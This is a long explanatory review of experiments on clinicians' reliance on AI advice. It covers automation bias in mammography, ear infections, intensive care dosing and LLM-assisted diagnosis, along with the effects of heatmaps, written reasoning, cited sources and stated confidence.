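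The decimal place in a risk estimate of 14.3% can suggest more precision than the data support. If the estimate came from 500 similar patients, about 14.3% of whom developed the condition, chance alone would give a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.143 × 0.857 / 500), or about 3 percentage points. The true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 17%. Narrowing the margin to the 0.05 points that the decimal place seems to imply would take nearly 1.9 million similar patients. Even then, the estimate might not hold for patients at another hospital.

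These experiments involved neither clinicians nor AI, so they don't show whether a decimal place changes what clinicians do. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate as an exact percentage, but nobody compared it with a rounded figure or a range. Precision may also impress clinicians less than it impresses volunteers guessing prices. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision can suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted. A doctor who knows how uncertain a prognosis is may well distrust a decimal place.

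### Fluent prose and stated confidence

LLMs write in complete, assured sentences whether or not they are right. Many researchers suspect that this style makes clinicians more likely to accept an LLM's mistakes, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. Physicians find the idea plausible. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, uses the term "fluency illusion" for the impression of authority that well-structured, confident language can create even when the content doesn't justify it. One physician in the study said that an answer may sound professional and still miss the context that makes it safe. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German trainees in general practice, some trainees described fluent answers as a possible source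 of bias, and three recalled cases where an LLM had nearly swayed them too far. These opinions and recollections don't establish that fluency was the cause, because the trainees cannot know whether a clumsier answer would have been less persuasive.

A direct test of the effect of wording would give clinicians the same wrong diagnosis, in confident prose for some and as a bare or hesitant statement for others, and compare how many in each group accepted it. The trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which wrong LLM advice misled trained physicians, cannot isolate this effect because it compared wrong advice with right advice.

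The closest newer experiment varied the voice instead. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 members of the public choose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms, hear an AI recommendation and then choose again. Some recommendations came in a warm, human-like voice and others in a flat, mechanical one. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their decisions. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The result counts a little against the idea that polished delivery persuades people, but it is weak evidence about written prose because the wording was the same in both voices. The human-like voice also included hesitations such as "ähm", which may have made it sound less sure.

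An LLM can also state how confident it is, in words or as a percentage. This helps only if the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that the confidence LLMs express in their text does not match the probabilities they compute internally. A doctor who reads "I am 95% certain" may therefore be reading a figure that does not measure the model's certainty.

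### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. It is meant to help clinicians notice when the model relied on the wrong parts.

In a randomised trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

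The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

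| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good, and adding heatmaps did not significantly reduce that harm. The results were compatible with anything from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of protection, so a modest benefit remains possible. But clinicians still did clearly worse with the biased model and its heatmaps than without AI. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. For example, a bright patch over the ribs could mean that the model was ignoring the lungs, or that the disease was behind the ribs.

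Heatmaps also added little in a task where the AI helped. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

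### Written reasons

LLMs can give their reasons in words, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge more easily than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three had answers from GPT-4, an older model, with a different format for each group: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

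Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The single diagnosis brought a gain of 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors.

The study's figures give that conclusion little support. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists repeated its wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a single diagnosis. The reasoning does not seem to have made them better at rejecting mistakes. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80% in that format and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Among cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format,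 step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although this left fewer cases to compare.

Radiologists did worst with the lists of possible diagnoses, giving the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. A wrong answer may look more credible when it is ranked above four alternatives. The model also made different mistakes in different formats, so its errors in the lists may have been easier to believe. Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought beforehand, so some of them may have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

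Physicians respond to the quality of the reasoning they see. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked a model's final output first in 153 of the 265 cases where they had preferred its reasoning, but in only 1 of the 50 where they had rejected its reasoning. They still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

### Why a convincing explanation may not expose an error

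An explanation helps a clinician tell right advice from wrong only if it tends to look less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right about 80 patients in 100, and its explanations look convincing 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Clinicians will then see convincing explanations for 72 patients the AI is right about and 18 it is wrong about. The AI is right in 80% of these 90 cases, the same as its overall accuracy, so a convincing explanation gives clinicians no reason to trust it more.

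Now suppose the explanation looks convincing for only 30% of the wrong answers. The convincing cases then include 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so the AI is right in 92% of them. It is right in only 8 of the 22 unconvincing cases, or 36%. In this situation, reading the explanation helps the clinician decide which answers to doubt.

Many explanations probably resemble the first case. Sánchez points out that heatmaps and similar methods are approximations computed after the prediction, and that two methods can contradict each other about the same output. An LLM can also write plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis. In the radiology experiment, whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

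Studies that use only correct advice cannot detect this problem, because anything that makes people follow the advice more often will look like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested explanations only with correct advice.

Citations are a more promising kind of explanation, because a doctor can compare the source with the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see an LLM's answer with its sources and decide again. The physicians also rated whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers cases where only the physician or only the LLM was right at first.

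| | At least one source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, then adopted the LLM's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, then gave up the right answer when the LLM was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians changed their minds more often when a source seemed to support the LLM's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. The gap between the two rates was 26 percentage points without apparent support and 12 with it, so physicians distinguished right advice from wrong less well with support. The second row contains only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves rated the sources. Those already persuaded by the answer may have rated the sources more generously, so the citations did not necessarily cause the switches.

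Relying on the sources was still reasonable. On questions that three physicians had rated, the LLM was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians found a supporting source and 66% of the time when they did not. The danger was in the other 7% of the first group, where the answer was wrong but most of the physicians thought a source supported it.

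## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

In experiments, clinicians given wrong AI advice accepted it or gave a wrong answer in anywhere from about a sixth to four-fifths of cases. Some errors were much harder to spot than others, and researchers differed in whether they counted accepted advice or wrong answers. A clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have given it anyway, so measuring the harm requires knowing how well clinicians do on the same cases without the advice. Several of the best-known experiments didn't test this.

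### Older decision support

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from medicine and other fields and reviewed 74. They estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 30 of 100 cases wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would bring the number to about 38. In one experiment described in the review, clinicians dropped a correct decision in favour of wrong advice in 6% of cases. Most of the reviewed research found that the software improved performance overall.

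Some later studies found much greater harm. In the prescribing experiment with Australian medical students, faulty alerts raised the risk of missing an unsafe medicine by 59%. Both figures compare people who received wrong advice with people who received none, so they measure the same kind of harm.

### Mammograms with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported what looks like a far larger effect. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for the patient. Each image came with a suggested category that seemed to come from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

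| Radiologists | Number | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

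The 60-point gap in the first row, between 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists had suggestions for every image, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% of the images right unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have got only 40% right, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and right ones raised it by 40.

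Sánchez points out that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. These two features may bias the result in opposite directions. Radiologists might be less watchful with a real system that is seldom wrong, because they would have fewer chances to notice its errors. But they might look harder at an image if a patient's treatment depended on it. The radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on, perhaps because they had got used to the task or were checking less.

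In a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings, ten breast-screening readers from the English health service interpreted 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These misses were omission errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time, which supports the idea that a missing flag leads people to search less carefully. The 32-point fall is a rough estimate because the experiment had only ten readers and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

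### Giving up a right answer

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students on ear infections. Participants looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose between an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum and a normal ear. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that seemed to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

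The three misleading images produced 777 pairs of answers, which give very different impressions of the harm depending on how one counts them.

| | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong after the AI's wrong advice | 585 of 777 (75%) |
| Already wrong without the AI | 455 of 777 (59%) |
| Right at first, then wrong after the AI's advice | 174 of 322 (54%) |

Accuracy on these images fell by 16 percentage points, from 41% before participants saw the wrong advice to 25% after. Participants were wrong 75% of the time after the advice, but most of them had already been wrong before they saw it. The 54% in the last row is the rate of over-reliance.

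Even that figure probably overstates the AI's influence slightly. In 44 cases, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI's advice was also wrong, which suggests that some people change their minds on a second look regardless of the advice. The three images were also harder than the others, which participants working alone got right 67% of the time. People may be easier to mislead when they are already unsure, and participants' average confidence on the three misleading images was only 3.2 out of 6, with or without the AI.

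The AI still raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, and accuracy on the other 18 images from 67% to 83%. Right advice raised accuracy per image by about as much as wrong advice lowered it, so an AI with these effects would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than half the time. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that people would keep trusting an AI that was often wrong.

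The trial by Jabbour and colleagues also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11 percentage points. The drops in accuracy in these two experiments are serious, but far smaller than the 60-point gap in the mammography figures.

### Dangerous doses

Clinicians reject most wrong advice in some settings. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) took 38 intensive care physicians on a simulated ward round, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician examined six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, prescribed again, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

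Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two involved extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

The errors were recognisable. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper. The physicians had also examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, and they were under no time pressure. They knew nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, and being asked whether they would stop the machine may have made them more suspicious. The experiment cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, but all are easier to arrange in a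 simulation than on a busy ward.

Physicians could also be influenced by recommendations they rejected. They changed their own prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's doses. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved towards the AI's dose and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. A doctor who would never give the tenfold dose an AI recommends might still double their own dose after seeing it. The physicians who moved furthest towards unsafe recommendations tended to ask for a second opinion, which would often have caught the problem.

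Each physician also had one case in which the nurse argued for the AI's unsafe recommendation, making up to three scripted attempts. This persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to let it go ahead.

### Trained physicians and a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong LLM advice in a randomised trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, but they didn't have to use the AI.

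The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva trial record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these were subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should have been able to identify.

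Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each of them, the final choice and sensible next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. According to the trial's preprint, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors.

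The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the gap in the flawed cases must have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, the gap among them would be about 40 points in the flawed cases. This is a rough estimate, because the physicians who consulted ChatGPT may have differed from the others and may not have consulted it about every case.

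The trial gives good evidence that errors in an LLM's advice can lower the performance of physicians who have learned to expect them. As Sánchez notes, no untrained physicians took part, so the trial doesn't show that the training failed. The gap might have been larger without it.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. Three of their six cases came with good advice. If they would have scored 70% unaided, the AI still helped them slightly overall, even though its errors lowered their scores a lot in the other three cases. If they would have scored 80%, they would have done better without it.

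### Does experience protect clinicians?

The mammography experiment suggests that experience reduces radiologists' tendency to follow wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. After wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were also swayed more, with an average bias of 4.0 on the researchers' measure, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced. But the very experienced group had only five radiologists, who each read 12 misleading images, for 60 readings in all.

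The Swedish ear study shows why such comparisons need unaided answers. The table covers the three images for which the AI was wrong.

| | Right without AI | Right after wrong AI advice | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Physicians with up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced physicians were right more often than any other group after wrong advice, but this was also true before it, and their accuracy fell by as many points as anyone else's. Proportionally, they lost less than the students, about a third of their accuracy compared with about half. Hedman and colleagues concluded that less experienced participants were more often misled. It would be equally fair to say that experience mainly gave physicians more right answers to begin with.

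A study of brain scans provides clearer evidence that experience protects against following wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) in 20 scans, with and without AI. The study's figures below are for scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, and each is out of 30 readings.

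| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 |

All three groups did about equally well without AI, so the difference between them must come from how they responded to the false alarms. Very experienced readers may know the harmless variations in blood vessels that can look like aneurysms. With so few readers, though, one unusually cautious or trusting person could change the results in a whole row.

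A small study of autism diagnosis suggests the same. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians diagnosed written cases, some with suggestions from AI software. When the software was wrong, none of the trainees' diagnoses were right, while two-thirds of fully trained clinicians' diagnoses were. But only two of the eight cases came with wrong suggestions, and no clinician saw more than one of them, so these results come from a small number of decisions.

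In the intensive care simulation, senior physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior physicians stopped 79%, which was not a significant difference. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Asking protects patients only if a senior colleague is available to answer.

The wider literature is also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Ten compared how experts and non-experts responded to AI advice. In five, experts agreed with the AI less often, and in the other five there was no clear relationship. Agreeing less often helps only when the AI is wrong, and only two studies in the review showed that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Experience probably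 helps most when clinicians have learned from it to recognise the particular mistake the AI is making.

### Is authority the cause?

None of these results shows that clinicians followed the advice because it came from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this by changing only the stated source of the advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the physicians were told it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight pieces of advice were wrong.

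Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under both labels, with no significant difference between them. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were not significantly more or less accurate.

Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists got both of their misleading cases wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. The radiologists' figures imply that they were right in about half of the misleading cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right in each case, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, which is close to what happened. Two misleading cases per person are hardly enough to distinguish doctors who are susceptible to wrong advice from those who were unlucky. None of the personal characteristics that the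 researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

Wrong advice was especially harmful when abnormalities were behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often miss them. A physician has to know where to look there before they can prove the advice wrong.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that AI has a special influence on physicians, but it reveals little about the influence of authority in general. An experienced radiologist is also an authority, so both labels could have encouraged deference equally. The physicians received advice on every case, so the experiment cannot measure how many of their errors the advice caused. It could also have missed a modest difference between the labels.

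Other comparisons of human and AI advice have had conflicting results. In two studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person. But Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice had more influence than human advice. Attitudes to AI have probably changed since 2021, when few physicians had used a chatbot, so the same labels might produce a different result today.

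Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) make a related objection to the Qazi trial. They argue that it shows the effect of bad information rather than automation bias, because the same advice would also mislead a physician if it came from a trusted colleague. The objection fits the X-ray experiment well. It is also hard to answer from the trial itself, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether that advice contained errors.

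The objection doesn't make the errors less harmful, and in practice consulting software differs from consulting a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it, whereas software may give its answer before they have looked. A fault in an AI can also affect patients in every hospital that uses it, not only the patients one mistaken colleague is asked about.

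### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

A trial could test the objection by giving physicians the same cases with no advice, wrong advice from a colleague, or identical wrong advice from an AI. The physicians would need to believe that the colleague and the AI had equally good records, since following a more accurate source more often is not a bias. The figures below are invented to show how accurate the physicians would be under each explanation.

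| | No advice | Wrong advice from a colleague | Wrong advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bad information matters | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| The AI has an additional influence | 75% | 65% | 55% |

Physicians with wrong AI advice score 55% in both rows. Suppose physicians with correct AI advice score 90% in both. A trial like Qazi's, which compares correct and wrong advice, would then find the same 35-point gap whichever explanation was true. It would also overstate the harm of wrong AI advice, which lowers scores by 20 points compared with no advice.

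Testing for authority bias requires another comparison. Some physicians could receive the wrong advice from a specialist, and others from a lower-status source with the same record, such as a medical student who had been right as often. If physicians followed the specialist more often, that would be authority bias. The same test could compare two AI systems with equal records, one from a famous university and one from an unknown company.

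Even if physicians followed colleagues and machines equally often, they might do so for different reasons. They might examine all the evidence and find a colleague's mistaken argument convincing, but accept the AI's answer without looking further. Only the second behavior fits the definition of automation bias. Researchers could provide a link to a test result that contradicts the advice, record who opens it, and compare that rate with the no-advice group's. This would identify physicians who skip the check, but not those who open the result without taking it in.

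A trial comparing wrong advice from an AI with wrong advice from a colleague would have to be large, because the difference between the two is probably smaller than the difference between right and wrong advice. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the Qazi trial planned to have 25 physicians per group, enough to detect a difference of 8 percentage points. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many physicians, so a similar trial would need about 100 per group to detect a 4-point difference between an AI and a colleague.

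## Do clinicians ignore good AI advice more often than they follow bad advice?

In most experiments that measure both mistakes, clinicians ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. But a fairly accurate AI gives much more good advice than bad, so clinicians have more chances to ignore good advice. Dividing the count of each mistake by the number of chances to make it narrows the gap, and in some studies the gap disappears.

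### Eight patterns of reliance

When a clinician answers a question before and after seeing the AI's advice, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns. In pattern 100, called harmful deference, the clinician over-relies on the AI by giving up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. In pattern 010, called harmful refusal, the clinician under-relies on the AI by keeping a wrong answer after seeing right advice.

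The counts below are invented. They cover 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right 80% of the time and the clinicians' first answers are right 70% of the time.

| Pattern | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 555 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 105 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 35 |
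| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 96 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 144 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 58 |

The clinicians refused good AI advice 60% of the time (144 of 240 chances) and followed bad advice 25% of the time (35 of 140). The ratio of the raw counts is higher, about four to one, because the clinicians had more chances to refuse good advice than to follow bad advice.

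These two rates mainly reflect how willing people are to change their minds. Clinicians who switched to the AI's answer at random in a third of disagreements would ignore two-thirds of the good advice and follow a third of the bad. To find out whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to compare how often clinicians switch when the AI is right (40% here) and when it is wrong (25%).

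The counts also show how the final answers compare with the clinician alone and with the AI alone. If N011 is the number of decisions with pattern 011, and N is the total, then:

final accuracy − clinician's first accuracy = (N011 + N001 − N100 − N110) / N

final accuracy − AI's accuracy = (N101 + N001 − N010 − N110) / N

The first formula gives +5.8 percentage points and the second −4.2. These clinicians perform better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

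### Six simulations with over 300 professionals

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six simulations in which medical professionals judged knee scans, spine X-rays, heart traces or endoscopy images. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the five studies for which the paper gives a figure. Clinicians kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with it, and they rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

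Clinicians' responses to AI advice varied a lot between studies. Radiologists reading knee scans changed their answers in 13% of their disagreements with the AI, and orthopaedic specialists reading spine X-rays did so in 44%. The spine specialists accepted good advice more often than they refused it, but there were only seven of them, reading 12 images each. In two other studies, the tendency to refuse good advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

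Cabitza and colleagues summarise the two failures with a pair of scores:

automation bias = log(odds of 100 / odds of 101)

self-anchoring bias = log(odds of 010 / odds of 011)

The odds of a pattern are its count divided by the count of all other decisions. A score of zero means clinicians made the harmful and the helpful choice equally often. The invented table gives −1.17 for automation bias and 0.46 for self-anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to one's own first answer. The paper's pooled scores are −1.83 and 0.56 in the text but −1.50 and 0.70 in a table. Both pairs mean clinicians usually kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

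The paper understates automation bias in these studies by calling it negligible. A score is negative whenever clinicians resist wrong advice more than half the time. The pooled scores imply that clinicians who were right at first gave up their answer in roughly 15% to 20% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

Clinicians also scored 28% on a measure the paper calls appropriate reliance, and this figure is easy to misread. The formula is:

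appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N111↑ + N000↓) / N

The arrows show changes in the clinician's confidence. If the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were all right, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident. If all three were wrong, it counts only if the clinician became less confident. Suppose that, in the invented table, confidence rises in 150 of the 555 cases where all three were right and falls in 10 of the 58 where all three were wrong. The score is then 36%, although 76% of the final answers are right. A clinician who was already fully confident in a right answer cannot become more confident, so the case counts against them. The 28% therefore does not mean that clinicians relied on the AI wrongly in the other 72% of cases.

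The paper is also inconsistent about how much the AI improved accuracy, giving a gain of 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results section. The pooled comparison has no group that reconsidered without AI, so part of the gain may have come from simply looking again.

### Endoscopists who kept their own answers

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for all eight patterns. In the study, 22 endoscopists viewed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet lining that can lead to cancer. They looked for early cancer and precancerous changes, both with and without AI.

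| Right before the endoscopist saw the advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both endoscopist and AI | 629 | 11 |
| Only the AI | 86 | 154 |
| Only the endoscopist | 50 | 20 |
| Neither | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists rejected good advice in 154 of 240 cases (64%) and followed bad advice in 20 of 70 (29%). By count, they rejected good advice nearly eight times as often as they followed bad advice.

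This ratio came almost entirely from the endoscopists' general reluctance to switch to the AI's answer, combined with the AI being right in most disagreements. It doesn't show that they particularly resisted good advice. They switched in 36% of cases where only the AI was right and in 29% where only they were right, so they hardly distinguished between the two. If they had switched at random in the same share of these 310 cases, the expected result would be 158 harmful refusals and 24 harmful deferrals, very close to what happened.

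In interviews, endoscopists often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that it "did not feel right". They may have overlooked a useful clue in how steadily the AI's coloured marking stayed on the screen. The marking was steady in 82% of successful corrections but in only 38% of the changes that introduced an error.

Roser and colleagues estimate that always following the AI's advice would have made around 16% more of the assessments correct. That figure includes the 165 cases in which endoscopists ended up wrong despite good advice, but leaves out the 55 in which they ended up right despite bad advice. The net gain would still have been large, at 110 cases, raising accuracy from 74% to 85%.

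### Studies in which the two rates are close

The picture is more even in two studies described earlier, the Swedish ear-infection study by Hedman and colleagues and the study by Chanda and colleagues in which dermatology physicians saw an LLM's answers with sources.

| | Refused good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Roser and colleagues | 64% | 29% |
| Hedman and colleagues | At most 52% | 54% |
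| Chanda and colleagues | 36% | 35% |

The 52% is an upper limit because Hedman and colleagues' accuracy figures do not show which answers changed. With good advice, the share of wrong answers fell from 33% to 17%, so at most 17 in every 33 wrong answers (52%) stayed wrong.

Physicians in the dermatology study refused good advice 61 times and followed bad advice 17 times, but they had more chances to make the first mistake and were no more prone to it. The sources may have made them more willing to change their minds, while the Swedish participants saw the photographs again in a new order and may have forgotten some of their first answers.

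Other dermatologists barely responded to advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, good advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by 7. Overall accuracy rose by about one point because good advice was more common. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) were more responsive, but still corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes with the AI's help.

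### Does judging first make people stubborn?

All these figures come from people who gave an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their answer. Clinicians who see the AI's output first might defer to it more.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* randomised trainee teachers to judge a classroom scenario either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation, and varied whether the recommendation was good or bad. Those who judged first were less easily misled by bad advice. They used good advice about as well as the others, though the results don't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Teachers choosing how to handle a classroom are a distant comparison for doctors.

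In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing the AI's opinion first or making their own judgement first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval about 1 to 16 points). Judging first may therefore have led some physicians to pass up good advice. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show how much harm judging first would prevent when the AI is wrong.

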